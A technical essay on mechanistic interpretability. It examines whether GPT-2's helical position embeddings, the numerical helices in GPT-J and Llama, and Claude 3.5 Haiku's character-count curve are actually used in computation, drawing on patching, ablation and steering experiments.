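$$p_n = r\,(\cos\omega n,\ \sin\omega n),\qquad \omega=2\pi/T.$$

Turning $p_i$ back by an angle $\omega N$ gives $p_{i-N}$. If a head uses the turned vector as its query and the plain $p_j$ as its key, their dot product is

$$r^2\cos\big(\omega(i-N-j)\big),$$

which is largest at $j=i-N$. The angle doesn't depend on $i$, so the same query and key weights work throughout the text. On a helix, the head can rotate the two circular coordinates and ignore the axis. The score peaks again every $T$ positions, so the head also needs some other cue, such as a preference for recent tokens, to pick the right peak.

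A straight line doesn't allow this. If position $n$ is the vector $nu$, the dot product of a query and a key is proportional to $ij$, which only rises or falls with $j$ and never peaks in between. A peak at $i-N$ needs a score such as

$$-(i-N-j)^2=-(i-N)^2+2(i-N)j-j^2.$$

The first term is the same for every $j$, so it doesn't affect the attention weights, and the second is a product of a query and a key. But the third requires the embedding to store $j^2$ as well as $j$, and the points $(j, j^2)$ lie on a parabola.

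GPT-2 rescales vectors before attention, which makes a line even worse at separating neighboring positions. Suppose each position is one unit further along the line, and the rest of the vector is perpendicular to the line and has length 100. After rescaling, the step from position 10 to 11 turns the vector by 0.57 degrees, but the step from 1,000 to 1,001 turns it by only 0.006 degrees, whereas steps around a circle are all the same size.

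However, a rotation is a poor way to pick out one token if the helix turns slowly, as GPT-2's does. Attention uses a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and scales the results to add up to one, so a score one unit higher gets 2.7 times the weight. With a score of $A\cos(\omega(i-N-j))$, the target gets 2.7 times the weight of its neighbour only if $A(1-\cos\omega)=1$. This requires an amplitude $A$ of about 5 for a period of 10, but about 5,900 for a helix with three turns over 1,024 positions. In one first-layer head that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* examined, the scores from comparing positions span about 40 units. GPT-2 divides them by 8 before the softmax, which leaves an amplitude of about 2.5. The visible helix therefore can't pick out a single token by itself, though the table also has fainter, faster waves that could sharpen the peak.

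### Does bounded length force a coil?

Another comment under the same post attributes the coil to limited space. If the vectors have to stay near the origin while neighbours stay a certain distance apart, a long curve has to bend back on itself. A short curve could form a circle, but a longer one would need to spread into more dimensions.

The nearly constant lengths that Gibson measured fit the premise, and *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* puts the length in the small model at about 3.35. Even on a circle with that full length as its radius, consecutive positions would be only 0.02 apart if all 1,024 were equally spaced over one turn, and 0.06 apart over three turns. In the two-layer model, the lengths also fall at first and then level off.

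But a bounded curve doesn't have to repeat. A sphere in 40 dimensions, about as many as GPT-2 uses for position, has room for a long curve without a period, such as the random walk with a pull towards the centre. The bound therefore explains why the curve bends, but not why it would have a regular period.

Another comment explains the shape more simply, arguing that a line is a helix that doesn't curve, so an exact line would be a coincidence. This is right in the sense that if the same rigid motion carries each position to the next, the positions form a helix in the general sense, which is straight only if the motion includes no rotation. The argument depends on translation symmetry, but not on any head using the rotation.

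### Blurring the table

The original post assumed that the position table is GPT-2's only source of information about a token's position. One test of this is to blur the table by replacing each row in a block of ten with the block's average. Positions 40 to 49 then share the same vector, so a head that rotated vectors from the table could no longer distinguish position 42 from position 43.

GPT-2 small's output hardly changes. Given a series of requests to repeat a quoted string, the model assigns more than 99 percent probability to "apple" coming first in "apple orange", and does the same for "orange" when the words are reversed. Groups of five or twenty rows also make little difference, and performance starts to break down only at groups of around 50 or 100.

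The main previous-token heads, which attend mostly to the token just before the current one, also keep working with the blurred table. The clearest example is L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from 0). Its average attention to the previous token is about a hundred times its attention at any other distance, and blurring the table leaves this pattern nearly unchanged.

GPT-2 can recover the lost detail because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, its outputs at positions 43 and 44 differ even though both positions have the same blurred vector, because position 43 attends to four tokens from that group of ten and position 44 attends to five. Blocking this route changes L4H11's attention pattern. The change appears when every fifth position can't attend to the one before it in layers 0 to 3, even though the table is intact.

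Blurring preserves the large-scale shape of the helix. The result therefore rules out that these heads find the previous token directly from the table, but the model could still use the helix over tens or hundreds of tokens.

### The curve that the early layers rebuild

Repeating one word 1,024 times isolates the positional part of the residual stream, because only position varies from token to token. By layer 2, this part forms another helix. Its three main directions are within about 10 degrees of those of the position embedding table, but it follows a quite different path through them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* also identifies five heads in layers 1 and 2 that write the current token's position into the residual stream again.

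Some heads depend on this rebuilt curve. Averaging it in groups of ten just before L2H2, an early previous-token head, badly damages that head's attention pattern, but the same change just before L4H11 does little damage.

L2H2's query points along the helix toward later positions, rather than at the previous token's point, so the scores rise from one token to the next. Future tokens would score highest, but the model blocks them. The head also gives a low score to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself, so the previous token ends up with the highest score. The head makes a characteristic error when a word occurs twice in a row, because the first copy also gets a low score.

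For a circle, pointing along the curve is also a fixed rotation, by a quarter turn forward whatever the distance. The score becomes

$$A\sin\big(\omega(j-i)\big),$$

which rises steadily as $j$ approaches $i$ from below. With three turns over the whole text, an amplitude of about 54 gives each token 2.7 times the weight of the one before it, compared with 5,900 for a peak at a chosen distance. The slope is also less sensitive to small amounts of token information that leak into the positional directions. A head could do the same with any smooth curve if it could work out the curve's direction from the current position. The period plays no part.

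Unlike L2H2, L4H11 has scores that actually peak at the previous token. It appears to combine signals from at least six earlier heads, including L2H2. Later layers use the result for copying. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When prompted to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", GPT-2 gives "turtle" a 99 percent probability of following "ninja". Changing L4H11's attention so that "pirate" appears to come after "ninja", and doubling the head's output, makes "pirate" the most likely next token, at 65 percent. Without the doubling, the change has little effect, probably because later layers also read the earlier heads' outputs directly.

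*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) looks for rotation in the weights themselves. It splits each head's combined query-key matrix into a symmetric part, which scores a pair of vectors the same in either order, and an antisymmetric part, which reverses sign when they change places. A rotation by $\theta$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}=\cos\theta\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\sin\theta\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

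so any look-back by rotation needs the antisymmetric part. Removing it from L4H11 raised the model's loss on a copying task by about 50 percent, and removing it from the induction head L5H1 raised the loss about eightfold. But measures of rotation taken from the matrix's complex eigenvalues didn't reliably help to predict which heads attend to the previous token, once the size of the antisymmetric part was known. This counts against the look-back rotation, though only mildly, because the matrix also compares the tokens' content and the positional rotation could be a small part of it.

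### How the first layer reads position

Two first-layer heads, L0H4 and L0H7, change markedly when the original table is blurred, so they do depend on its fine detail. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* lists both among three heads that attend mainly to the last five tokens, in much the same way at every position. The attention weights of six other heads decay over about 50 tokens, which is gradual enough to need an amplitude of only about 1 on a helix with three turns.

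*Positional kernels of attention heads* calculates how each head would distribute its attention if all tokens had the same content. It sorts these patterns into sharp local decay, slow decay and nearly uniform attention, and reports no type that peaks at a chosen distance, such as seven tokens back. To compare heads, it uses an effective token count,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on position $i$. Equal attention to 50 tokens gives a count of 50. In GPT-2 small and medium, heads with broad patterns are common in the second layer and local ones follow in the third and fourth. GPT-2 XL, whose table barely looks like a helix, has a similar arrangement to some extent.

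*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* separates what position alone contributes to a first-layer score:

$$\frac{p_i W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are rows of the table, $W$ combines the head's query and key weights, $b$ comes from the query bias, and each $\sigma$ is the normalization at that token. A look-back rotation could only be in the first term, because the second is the same for every current position $i$. The second term rises almost steadily with $j$, so it gives recent tokens higher scores without any rotation. The first term has visible waves but is also high for nearby tokens. After the softmax, the waves almost disappear and the higher weight on nearby tokens remains. On ordinary web text, L0H7 attended much as these weights predict, while L0H1 mostly attended to the current token because matching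 content outweighed position.

This is the most direct evidence that the first layer makes little use of the oscillation. It is specific to GPT-2's design, since many later models have neither a position table nor a query bias.

In the first layer, the query and key matrices overlap with the strongest directions of the position table far more than chance would produce. The MLP's input weights align with the main token directions instead and barely overlap with the main positional ones, so the MLP processes a given token in much the same way at any position. Attention therefore reads the subspace that contains the helix, but this doesn't show that it uses the helix itself, because an arc in that subspace would give the same overlap.

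Some MLP neurons may still use position. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally*, a post from October 2025, describes a simplified version of a method that GPT-2 appears to use to measure the distance between two copies of a token. Let $f(x)$ be the point for position $x$ on any smooth curve, and place markers at intervals along it. Near a marker $s$, the curve is almost straight, so

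$$x-y\approx\frac{f'(s)\cdot\big(f(x)-f(y)\big)}{\lVert f'(s)\rVert^2}.$$

Two attention heads supply the difference $f(x)-f(y)$. Each marker has a pair of neurons that switch on only when the positions are near it. One neuron adds the distance signal to its input and the other subtracts it, so the difference between their outputs cancels shared noise and leaves the distance.

This method doesn't need a helix, because it works on any curve that doesn't come close to crossing itself. On a straight line, a single marker would be enough. The method also can't explain why a helix appeared in the two-layer model, which has no MLP neurons.

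### Shifting and removing positions

If GPT-2 relied only on relative positions, moving a whole sentence to later positions should make little difference. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) tested this by keeping the start marker in place and starting the sentence at a later position, such as 102. GPT-2 and OPT became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For GPT-2, more than 70 percent of the sentences were most predictable with no shift.

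The look-back rotation alone would not produce this, but other parts of GPT-2 may be responsible. The shift leaves a gap between the start marker and the first word that never occurred in training. It also moves short sentences out of the widely spaced first hundred positions, and creates a mismatch between the table and the position that early layers infer from the number of preceding tokens. Comparing two large shifts would be a fairer test of the rotation. Sinha and colleagues did something close to this by fine-tuning models at shifts of 0, 100, 200 or 300 and testing them at the others. Performance dropped when the fine-tuning and test shifts differed, although fine-tuning itself may have tied the task to particular positions.

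GPT-2 can also learn without the table. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, multiplying the position vectors by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, ended at 19.7 or 19.8 for every version, even with a multiplier of 0. This agrees with *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022). Larger multipliers still led to stronger induction scores, so the table did affect the heads.

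In the trained GPT-2, one clear causal role of the position table involves the row for the first position, which isn't on the helix. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* found that removing all position vectors greatly reduces later tokens' attention to the first position, while setting the start marker's token vector to zero preserves 99.7 percent of that attention.

### The missing replacement experiment

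Nobody appears to have replaced GPT-2's helix with another smooth curve and retrained the model. Wennberg and Henter came closest with ALBERT, but their learned function of the offset can work without a position table, so it doesn't test which curve best represents position.

A direct test would train models that differ only in their fixed position tables, which would trace a helix, a gentle arc or a smooth random path with the same vector lengths and spacing. The arc should work about as well as the helix if early heads mainly use the direction of the curve, but worse if they use the look-back rotation. Final perplexity may not reveal a difference, since models without any table reach the same value, so the test would also need to track how quickly previous-token heads form and how precise they are.

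A test that needs less compute would keep the trained model's other weights and replace its position embedding table with a fitted helix, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for numbers, or remove one wave from the table at a time. One reader of the original helix post asked whether GPT-2 could train with only three positional coordinates. People who replied guessed that it would do slightly worse, but none reported trying it.

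## Interventions on addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the proposal that language models add two numbers by adding angles. They replaced the models' original number vectors with points from their fitted helix and measured how much this restored the correct answer. This kind of replacement experiment is missing for GPT-2's positions.

### Adding 37 and 25 on a clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 for one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, and Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock algorithm. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at 252° and 25 is at 180°. Together they make 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, and 72° is where every number ending in 2 lies. The other circles of the helix work the same way:

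| Period | 37 | 25 | Sum of the angles | What it implies about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Ends in 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | 62 or 162 |

The circles correct one another's errors. If the correct answer is 62, an error of 10° on the period-100 circle shifts the result by almost three, but 62 is still the nearest number with the last digit, 2, given by the other circles. Distinguishing 62 from 162 requires a component for overall size.

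A transformer has no direct way to add angles. Its residual stream adds vectors, and the sum of two points on a circle points halfway between them. Halfway between 252° and 180° is 216°, which is the place of numbers ending in 6. To reach 72°, the model needs products of sines and cosines:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

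For 37 and 25 these are 0.309 and 0.951, the coordinates of the point at 72°. The products most plausibly come from the MLPs. If a neuron adds two readings $x$ and $y$ and squares the result, its output is $x^2+2xy+y^2$, which contains the product $xy$. Real neurons use other curved functions, but these also yield products mixed with unwanted terms, which further neurons can cancel.

### Four stages in GPT-J

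GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it solves a problem such as "37+25=" in four stages:

1. The vectors at the two number tokens form helices.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few heads turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

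They tested the first stage by patching in substitutes for the true vector of $a$. For each substitute, the table gives the rise in the correct answer's score at the best layer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. "Circles" are the helix without its linear term, and "PCA" keeps the first nine principal components of the true vector.

| Task | True vector | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
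| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a/5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $1.5a$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix keeps 86 percent of the true vector's effect. It does better than PCA, presumably because PCA selects directions by variance and so misses low-variance directions that the model uses. The linear term adds little, since the period-100 circle already roughly encodes the size of numbers below 100.

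The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation result is the most informative because the model only has to repeat the number $a$. The helix still recovers only 68 percent of the effect on this task, so the number vectors must contain useful information that the helix formula leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also removed the helix's directions from the residual stream. GPT-J's performance on addition fell about as much as when they removed the whole state at that layer, so the later layers depend on this subspace. But removing any set of directions that held a number's last digit and size would probably reduce performance by a similar amount, whatever shape the numbers formed there.

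For the second stage, they patched attention heads at the last token. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads recovers 83.9 percent of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these, nearly all in layers 9 to 14, attend to the two numbers and write vectors that fit the helices for $a$ and $b$. Five later heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, write the helix for the sum directly to the output. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, write all three helices and may help form the sum.

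Most of the computation happens in the MLPs. Eleven of them, all in layer 14 or later, account for 95 percent of the effect of patching all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, the MLP outputs fit the helix for $a+b$ increasingly well and affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the fit worsens and the MLPs increasingly affect the answer's score directly. At some layers, the nine-function helix for the sum is a better substitute for the last token's state than 27 principal components.

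Single neurons follow the same division. GPT-J can solve 80 percent of the test prompts with 4,587 of its neurons, about 1 percent, when every other neuron is fixed at its average. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of linear terms and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The formula has 27 coefficients per neuron to describe 10,000 addition problems, so it isn't very flexible. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, GPT-J kept about three quarters of its performance. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 respond mostly to the waves in $a$ and $b$, and later ones respond mostly to the waves in $a+b$.

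These experiments locate the step from two numbers to their sum fairly well. They don't show how the MLPs carry it out, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate the trigonometric identity in the model.

### Carrying the one

GPT-J's mistakes offer some indirect evidence on that step. A model that adds column by column and fails to carry gets 52 for 37 + 25, which is ten too low. Such errors should cluster in problems where the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant clustering, although answers that are ten too low are GPT-J's most common numerical error. They attribute these errors to the fourth stage. The scores for possible answers rise and fall with period 10, so 52 and 72 also score well when the answer is 62, and a general tilt towards smaller numbers favours 52. The lack of significant clustering is weak evidence against column-by-column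 addition in GPT-J, because the test could have missed a small difference.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found what looks like the opposite in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Linear probes could read from the last token whether a three-digit addition involved a carry, with almost perfect accuracy by layer 19. But the probes could also tell neighbouring sums such as 500 to 509 apart at about the same layer, and that may be all it takes. The carry out of the last column is

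$$\frac{a_0+b_0-s_0}{10},$$

where $a_0$, $b_0$ and $s_0$ are the last digits of the two numbers and the sum. If a linear probe can read those three digits, it can read the carry too, even if the model never computed one. Yan didn't run interventions, so the result can't show that Llama uses carries.

### What the polynomial and the shuffled order exclude

The polynomial in the patching table uses the powers of $a$ from 1 to 9, so it has as many terms as the helix. It has at most eight turning points, which is enough to follow a slow curve over the numbers 0 to 99 but not ten cycles of the last digit or fifty alternations between even and odd. It scores 3.09 against the helix's 7.21, which rules out the possibility that GPT-J adds using only a smooth representation of size. This is the best intervention evidence that the fast periods matter for addition. On division by 5, where the answer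 depends mainly on size, the polynomial does exactly as well as the helix.

A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula can't fit just any set of a hundred vectors. But shuffling removes smoothness as well as the periods, so this control can't show which of the two matters.

Neither control rules out a digit code, because waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 would capture much of such a code, and patching them in would restore much of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark's baselines omit two fairer comparisons with the helix. One is a formula with a free vector for each last digit plus a few terms for size. The other is a helix with the wrong periods, such as 3, 7 and 11, which is equally flexible and keeps the numbers in order.

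### The Pizza algorithm

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some small transformers learn modular addition by a different route, which they called the Pizza algorithm. It starts from the vector sum that the Clock has to avoid. For two points on the unit circle at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha+\cos\beta\\ \sin\alpha+\sin\beta\end{pmatrix}=2\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

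For 37 and 25 this vector points to 216°. Doubling the angle gives 432°, or 72°, which is the correct angle for 62. An MLP can double the angle without multiplying a value read from one number by a value read from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that later work described how the MLPs in such models approximate this doubling by a form of numerical integration.

The weakness of this method is that the factor in front shrinks to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On the period-10 circle, this happens with 3 and 8, or with 41 and 26. A model that adds this way should have a weaker signal for such pairs, whereas the exact Clock's signal is equally strong for all pairs.

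Kantamneni and Tegmark's neuron fits don't distinguish between the two methods. A neuron that reads both circles equally receives $\cos\alpha+\cos\beta$, which is one wave in $a$ and one in $b$ under their formula. By the identity above, the same input is also the first step of the Pizza algorithm. Both methods end with a point at the angle of the sum, so the helix for $a+b$ at the last token doesn't distinguish between them either.

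### A bag of heuristics

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. In their account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the problem and raise the scores of answers that fit it, and the model outputs the correct answer because its score is raised the most. They studied some of the same models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, including GPT-J.

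The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active when the sum is even and raises the scores of all even numbers would be both a heuristic and the period-2 component of the helix. Similarly, suppose ten neurons each respond to a different last digit of the sum, and each adds a vector pointing to that digit's place on a circle. The state after this MLP would fit the period-10 part of the helix perfectly, even though no neuron had rotated anything. The neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark analyzed partly fit this description. Those with the most direct effect on the output raise and lower the scores of answers periodically, often with the same period that dominates their input.

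The helix describes what the MLPs write, and the heuristics describe how single neurons contribute to it. The accounts differ on whether the neurons follow a common rule. If the neurons add angles, their responses should rise and fall gradually, in waves that combine into one rotation. Under the heuristics account, the responses could instead be an uneven collection of patterns that happens to cover most problems.

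Yan lists some evidence for the second picture, including tests in which models gave different answers to $A+B$ and $B+A$. The Clock algorithm gives the same result in either order, so such errors suggest that something else contributes. Yan also mentions that models fail when unfamiliar symbols replace the digits, but this is weak evidence against a helix, because a new symbol has no position on the helix.

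Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum works noticeably less well as a substitute in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. In a blog post on the paper, Kantamneni says that models likely combine several algorithms, and suggests that Llama's gated MLPs favour other ways of adding. In a gated MLP, each neuron computes two linear projections of the residual stream, passes one (the gate) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two. This explanation is a little odd, since the Clock requires multiplication. The helix formula may instead leave out periods that Llama uses, since later probes on the same model also recovered periods of 20 and 50.

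### Months and weekdays as ordinary numbers

Feucht and colleagues tested the link between the shape of a model's representations and how it computes, using cyclic arithmetic, which suits a circle. Llama-3.1-8B represents months and weekdays on circles, but to find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

Llama's errors already suggest this. On a circle, counting four months from November is no harder than counting four months from January. With offsets of up to 24 months, it answers every question correctly when the month's number and the offset add up to 12 or less, but only 55 percent when the sum is larger. Weekdays and hours show the same pattern.

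To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a version of patching that trains a small set of directions. If $R$ is a matrix whose columns are these directions, the patched state is

$$h = h_o + RR^{\top}(h_c-h_o),$$

where $h_o$ comes from the original prompt and $h_c$ from the other one. Training picks directions for which the swap has a chosen effect. For example, copying only the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

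Such swaps work for the month in 93 percent of cases and for the offset in 98 percent when made at the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18. Right after that MLP, swaps of the month mostly fail and swaps of the result start to work. The same layer matters for weekdays, hours and plain addition. A circle for the resulting month or weekday can be read reliably at the last token only from about layer 22, after the addition.

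Directions trained to make an intervention succeed may not be ones the model normally uses. The swaps between tasks are more convincing, since nobody trained the directions for them. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February, and across such swaps it was about as accurate as on ordinary month questions. When results are copied from month questions into addition prompts, the sums 9 and 21 stay distinct, although both correspond to September. Even for month questions that Llama gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap produces the correct sum (here 30) 63 percent of the time, which shows that in those cases Llama added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

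The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. Swapping from a weekday question into plain addition gives answers that are four too high, as if Monday were number 5, but steering works best when Saturday is 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

### Steering at ten times the normal strength

The swaps show that Llama forms an ordinary sum, but not that it stores the sum as waves. Feucht and colleagues tested this with probes that read the sine and cosine of the sum at each period, which they had trained only on prompts like "8+5=". To steer the model to a sum of $n'$, they changed the state after layer 18 so that the two readings at period $T$ became

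$$10\,r_T\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right),$$

where $r_T$ is the original distance from the centre of the circle. For "four months after March", the true sum is 7, and steering to 6 should turn July into June.

Averaged over prompts, most of the probability moved to the intended answer for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Probes trained on "8+5=" can change an answer about months, which is strong evidence that the tasks share these directions.

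The factor of 10 weakens the case that the circles alone carry the answer. If later layers read the sum only from these circles, moving the point to the correct angle at its normal distance should be enough. Either the probes capture only some of the directions that matter, or later layers also get the sum from elsewhere. Levy and Geva likewise had to enlarge their digit components 19-fold. Steering results also vary a lot between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

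### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that write the sum. Only 28 of the more than 14,000 neurons in layer 18's MLP passed their threshold for the share of a neuron's output that goes into the trained directions for plain addition. The table gives Llama's accuracy with these 28 neurons switched off, and with all the other neurons in that MLP switched off instead. For months and weekdays, it covers offsets of up to one cycle.

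| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |

The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For instance, neurons in the period-5 group respond to every fifth sum and write into the plane of the period-5 circle. With only the 28 neurons on, most of the extra errors in addition occur when both numbers are large, so the threshold probably missed some neurons with long periods.

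Two neurons handle parity. One responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Switching off only these neurons shifts probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as expected if the period-2 component separates adjacent answers. Each neuron could be described as a heuristic, and together they write the period-2 component.

The larger groups look more like parts of one calculation. For "four hours after 18:00", the output vectors of the neurons in each group add up to a vector that points roughly at 22 on that group's circle, though no single neuron's output points there. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons are "split", meaning that the gate depends mainly on one input and the second reading mainly on the other, so the neuron multiplies a function of the hour by a function of the offset. In plain addition, both readings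 of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers.

### Training only the circles

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked whether more regular circles make Llama-3.1-8B better at adding months. They extended the task to offsets of up to 95 months. The model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3 percent of questions overall.

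They trained a small adapter in layer 4, with about 55,000 adjustable numbers, and left the rest of the model fixed. The training never used the model's answers. It only pulled the state at layer 18 towards ideal circles for the month and the offset. For a value $v$ and a period $T$ of 2, 5, 10 or 20, the target was

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T}\right),$$

turned and scaled to match the model's existing circle. A second term kept the points for each value from collapsing onto one spot. The method does need labels for the inputs, such as 6 for June.

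Accuracy rose to 73.3 percent with the geometric adapter, compared with 71.9 percent for an adapter trained on the correct answers. Both used only questions with sums up to 24. On sums from 49 to 96, the geometric adapter reached 67.9 percent and the answer-trained adapter 58.6 percent. These figures use each method's best settings. When Todd and colleagues instead chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8 percent overall.

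Other training targets help to show what made the difference:

| Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.3% |
| Ideal circles, four periods | 73.3% |
| Period 2 only | 63.0% |
| The model's own average points in the same planes, enlarged | 61.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| Ideal circles in random directions | 28.4% |
| Ideal circles with the values shuffled | 10.2% |

The directions and the order of the values clearly matter, while the circular shape matters less. Training on period 2 alone, where the circle reduces to one point for even numbers and another for odd, gives more than two thirds of the improvement, and a straight line gives nearly as much. True circles add another 10 to 13 points.

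Todd and colleagues next copied the trained model's sharper circles at layer 18 into the original model, one prompt at a time. This raised the original model's accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent, which suggests that the circles were not the whole cause of the trained model's improvement. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' states differed most raised accuracy to 68.9 percent. Those directions mainly encode the sum. When the team replaced the values along them with averages over prompts with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5 percent, but averages over prompts with the same offset lowered it to 22.2 percent.

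Training the input circles had thus produced a cleaner representation of the sum, outside the planes that the training targeted. The patch may have failed partly because it came too late. Todd and colleagues patched a state that already contains the sum, so the sharper circles for the month and the offset probably arrived after the MLP that adds them. The failure therefore doesn't show that Llama ignores the input circles, but it does mean that the rise to 73.3 percent isn't direct evidence that Llama computes with them.

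### Whether the model rotates anything

The interventions show that the last token carries Fourier components of the sum, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and that later layers use them. They leave open whether a model computes the sum by rotating a helix.

Almost any method of addition would produce a helix for $a+b$, though Kantamneni and Tegmark treat that helix as compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm. A model that represents the number 62 in a certain form would naturally represent the answer 62 in the same form, whether it rotated, doubled an angle or looked up 37 + 25 in a memorised table. For whole numbers, a complete table of last digits computes the same function as the trigonometric identity.

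The best evidence that Llama does something close to angle addition is the small number of neurons involved. Two numbers have 25 possible pairs of remainders modulo 5, so a table with one neuron per pair would need 25 neurons. Feucht and colleagues found six in the period-5 group, so each must respond in a graded way to many pairs, as products of waves do. Adding angles on one circle takes four products, so six neurons is plausible, although the gate distorts each product and the resulting arrow only roughly matches the correct angle.

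A direct test would use points between the whole numbers. An experimenter could move the vector for 37 smoothly along the period-10 circle towards 38 and measure the angle of the sum just after the MLP that computes it. If the MLP adds by rotation, that angle would advance at the same steady rate. If it uses neurons tuned to separate digits, the angle would jump or the signal would fade halfway between the two numbers. Gupta and colleagues saw such jumps when they moved an activation around Llama's ring of weekdays, but they measured the model's final behaviour, which can change in steps even if the sum itself moves smoothly.

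## The rippled curve of character counts

The best evidence that a language model computes with the shape of a curve comes from line breaking. To continue text with lines of fixed width, a model must end each line before it runs over, but the input doesn't label tokens with their length or mark the edge of the page. Gurnee and colleagues traced most of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to do this.

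In the main example from Gurnee and colleagues, earlier lines show that the limit is about 50 characters. The current line has reached 42 characters and ends just before the name of the element with atomic number 13. "Aluminum" with its space and full stop needs ten characters, so the model should start a new line. They pair this with a prompt about element 50, where the answer, "tin", fits. To get both right, a model needs the length of the current line, the width of the earlier lines, and the length of the next word. Haiku manages this for every width they tried, from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

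### How Haiku stores the count

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's early residual stream over all tokens with the same number of characters since the last newline. This gave 150 vectors, one per count. Six principal components capture 95 percent of their variance, and the vectors form the helix-like curve described earlier.

A sparse dictionary divides the same curve into overlapping patches. Ten of the dictionary's 10 million features follow the count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows. Usually two features are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Vectors rebuilt from these ten features alone follow nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at each feature. Dictionaries of other sizes produced features with similar ranges.

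Several attention heads build the curve together. Each important first-layer head attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, which differs by head, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but their sum is curved. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The count is still approximate, since probes trained to predict the exact number have a typical error of about five characters.

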